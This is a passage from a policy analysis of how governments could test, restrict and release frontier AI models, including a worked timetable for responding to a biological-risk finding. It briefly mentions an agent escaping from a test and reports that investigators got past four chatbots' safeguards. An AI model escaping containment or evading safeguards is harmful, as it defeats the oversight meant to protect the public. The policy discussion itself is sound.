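The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then appeal to the federal district court in Washington. The bill's summary gives no deadline for the hearing. Two weeks would be reasonable, given how quickly competitors catch up with a leading model. The restriction should normally stay in force during the appeal, since a mistaken release may be impossible to undo.

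Congress should not have to learn about restrictions from the press. In August 2026, its members were asking why CAISI had stopped making its reports public, according to the Associated Press. A rule could require officials to give the relevant committees the evidence for any restriction within a week of imposing it, in classified form if necessary. The yearly public figures that De Mooy proposes should also include how many restrictions a hearing officer or judge overturned, because a high number would be a sign that officials act on weak evidence.

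A restriction should be lifted only on the same kind of evidence that led to it. If experts got dangerous answers past a filter, new experts should try to defeat the repaired version in an agreed number of attempts. If a trial found that the model doubled novices' success in the laboratory, a better score on a written test would not be enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to lift an order once the developer met its conditions or the risk had passed. That would prevent officials from adding demands after the developer has done what they asked.

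### Whether stated penalties keep developers away

A developer has a reason to avoid a voluntary test that could stop its launch. If it thinks its next model has a 10% chance of failing, and a failure would delay sales worth $20 million a day by 60 days, submitting the model has an expected cost of $120 million. If untested models face no restriction, a company that cares only about profit will not submit its model.

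Officials can change this by restricting dangerous models whether or not the developer submitted them. But they will miss some faults in models they never tested. If they would discover only half of these faults, the delay for a dangerous untested model has to exceed 120 days before staying out brings a longer expected delay than submitting the model. This threshold is the delay inside the scheme divided by the chance of discovering the fault outside it. If that chance is low, the required delay becomes unreasonably long, which is a good argument for making the test mandatory.

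Stated penalties could also encourage developers to submit late, when customers are waiting and officials would find it embarrassing to intervene. A fixed review period that begins when the testers receive the model removes this advantage, because submitting late delays the launch. The rule could also reward early submission by imposing no restriction for a fault the developer fixes before the review ends.

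Developers may withhold models from testing even when the tester cannot punish them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that UK AISI, which has no regulatory powers, would not be able to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute still published results on two OpenAI models in December, so OpenAI, at least, had not stopped cooperating altogether.

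Not all developers oppose formal consequences. Rozenshtein notes that days before the order against Fable 5, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the government to have the power to block unacceptably risky models, with protection against political favouritism. An OpenAI executive told Politico in June that the company would push for mandatory evaluations. A Just Security article suggests that large companies may like such rules partly because they keep out competitors. Even so, these statements are evidence against the claim that any stated penalty would drive the main developers away.

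Leaving penalties unstated has some advantages. Officials can respond to a danger that nobody foresaw, and a company that can't tell where the penalties begin may be more cautious. Rozenshtein also cites the former judge James Baker's observation that the government can sometimes get its way in consultations because a power might be available, without ever using it.

But caution helps only if companies know which risks to guard against, and in June, as the Foundation for American Innovation complained, they didn't. A developer could spend heavily on a filter for biological questions and then have its model blocked over a software flaw. It might conclude that its money is better spent on a well-connected lobbyist than on improving its safeguards.

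Leaving penalties unstated also favours companies with access to the White House. Just Security argues that large developers may gain more from influencing officials' discretion than from a comprehensive law. The Center for American Progress describes a more direct abuse, in which a president restricts one company's model and approves a model from a competitor his family has invested in.

Just Security doubts that making the American process mandatory would help, because a mandate would entrench the companies that shaped the process. That is a good reason to let smaller developers and the public comment on the rule before it takes effect, but not a good reason to go without a rule.

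Others would keep the process voluntary. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in May that the administration lacked the authority to impose a review and that CAISI and CISA already had the tools for a voluntary one. Such a process could give defenders a head start against hackers, but it would not stop a developer from releasing a model despite a serious warning about biological risk.

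On balance, it is better for a government to state the consequences of a failed test, provided they also apply to developers that refuse the test. A government without the power to impose them can still publish a timetable, the kinds of evidence it considers and the requests it will make after a failure.

### Open models

For an open model, officials have to decide before the developer publishes the weights, based on tests of the model without its safeguards. The developer can still release the model in stages. For example, it could offer the model on its own servers for three months while outside researchers look for dangerous abilities, and publish the weights only if they find none. Users would have less independence during the delay, but researchers could discover a fault while the developer can still keep the weights private.

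If testers discover the danger after a model is published, officials have to rely on other defences. They can warn health agencies and companies that make custom DNA, or help operators repair vulnerable software. Punishing the developer will not remove existing copies of the model, though restricting its next model might prevent additional harm.

### An equally capable rival

A developer whose model fails may reply that a competitor already sells an equally dangerous one. Officials should check that claim within a fixed time, such as two weeks, by running the same tasks on both models. If the claim is true and the competitor's model is also closed and American, the same restriction should normally apply to both. Restricting only the first model would leave the developer that submitted its model for testing worse off than the one that did not.

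The two companies might prefer to hold back their models together, but competition law may discourage them from agreeing to do so. An amendment proposed by Representative Bob Latta would exempt companies that coordinate delays or other limits on AI to reduce security risks, if they first made a written submission (Latta, 2026). Officials would have to watch these agreements closely, since companies could use a safety delay to protect their existing products from a cheaper newcomer.

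If the rival is a foreign open model, officials should check whether it is as useful to an attacker as the model that failed, because two models with similar average scores can differ greatly in virology. If they are equally useful, warning defenders is likely to do more good than a ban.

### Danger inside the company

A model can do harm before its developer shares it with anyone, for example if an agent escapes from a test. To prevent this, officials would need to restrict the model's use inside the company, perhaps by disconnecting it from the internet or giving fewer employees access. Crowell & Moring notes that the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would extend to development and internal use. For the most capable models, testing should therefore begin before the developer's own staff use them widely.

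Restrictions on internal use are harder to enforce than a ban on sales because outsiders can't see whether the company obeys them. Inspectors would need access logs and the power to interview staff, and employees who report violations would need protection. A violation might show up as unexplained computer activity or missing entries in the logs.

### A model that fails only without its safeguards

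When a closed model is dangerous only without its safeguards, officials have to judge how hard the safeguards are to defeat and how well the developer protects the weights. If the safeguards are strong but the developer's security is weak, requiring stronger security before release is a better response than a ban.

Governments should not assume that a model has strong safeguards just because it refuses direct requests. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that government investigators got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in less than 12 hours of testing on each, but ran too few trials to compare the four.

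A rule could instead require safeguards to withstand a set amount of expert effort, such as 100 hours by a team that has not worked on the model before. Approval would last only while that result held. If someone later found an easy way past the safeguards, the developer would have to report it and repair the model by a fixed deadline.

### A biological alarm on day 20

Suppose an American developer plans to give a closed model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 March 2027 and to everyone on 1 May. The NSA has designated it as a covered frontier model, and the government receives it on 30 January, which is day 1. By day 12 testers have found that its safeguards reliably stop hacking requests. (The order has no pass mark, so this is the closest a covered model can come to clearing the cyber test.)

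On 18 February, day 20, two of three biologists at an Energy Department laboratory get the release version to give detailed help with making a dangerous virus. The result is a serious warning, but it comes from only a few hours of work and does not measure uplift.

The US order does not require anyone to act that day. The laboratory may have needed the developer's consent to test biology at all. Officials can tell the developer about the alarm, and between days 21 and 29 they can ask it to repair the model or delay release, but the developer can refuse. The government's 30 days end on 28 February. The developer can then release the model, with the fault still in it, to the banks and power companies on 1 March and to the public on 1 May. To prevent this, officials would have to find another legal power, most likely export controls, and prepare an order in the ten days after the alarm.

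The EU rules would require more of the developer, but not by a fixed date. Suppose the developer has signed the Code of Practice and plans to launch in Europe on 1 May. Once it hears about the alarm, it must reassess the risk and may not proceed until it finds the risk acceptable. But if American officials keep the result secret, the developer and the EU's AI Office might not know about it on day 20.

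If the AI Office hears on day 25, it can start a discussion with the developer and ask it to limit advanced virology. The Commission's powers to evaluate, restrict or recall the model are clearest once the model is on the European market. That could happen as early as 1 March if one of the partners is a European bank. The developer would have to give evaluators access by the date in the Commission's request and could face a fine for refusing. But the Commission would not have to decide by day 30 or before the public launch.

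The table shows what each side would have to do under a rule with defined steps. The 45-day and 90-day limits come from the FRONTIER Act, and the other deadlines are illustrative.

| Day | Testers and officials | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (18 February) | Send the developer and the deciding official a written alarm that names the subject and type of request | Save the tested version and restrict employees' access to its advanced biology |
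| 21 | Appoint a second team of biologists who have not seen the first team's prompts | Name a cleared employee to receive the details |
| 22 | Give that employee the evidence | Supply a version that does not refuse, along with the filter's records |
| 23–27 | Have the second team test both versions | Start the repair and answer the team's questions within a day |
| 28 | Send a draft finding | Accept it or dispute it in writing |
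| 29 | Consider the reply alongside the cyber result | Correct any factual errors |
| 30 (28 February) | Issue one decision with reasons, which may include a 45-day hold on advanced biology | Comply, and appeal if it disagrees |
| 31 (1 March) | Publish a notice of the restriction | Give partners the model with advanced biology switched off |
| 37 (7 March) | Give congressional committees the evidence by this date | Continue the repair |
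| 50 (20 March) | Begin the retest with new experts | Deliver the repaired model by this date |
| 60 (30 March) | Report the result to the official and the developer | Propose further changes if the repair failed |
| 75 (14 April) | Lift the hold, or issue a final order of up to 90 days | Prepare for launch, or comply and appeal |

If the second team can't reproduce the result by day 27 and nothing else supports it, the official should withdraw the alarm on day 30, and the launch would go ahead as planned. If the team confirms the result, the banks and power companies still get the model on time, because they don't need advanced virology to look for software flaws. The public launch can also go ahead on schedule if the repaired model passes by 14 April.

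If the repair fails, a final order could last until 13 July. The developer could still launch on 1 May without the advanced biology, or limit that part to vetted scientists. Both options work only if the model is closed. If the developer planned to publish the weights on 1 March, users could undo a restriction on biology, so the official would have to hold back the entire model on day 30.

The timetable also depends on a second team being available at a day's notice, so the government would have to recruit biologists with security clearances and pay for their time before any model failed.
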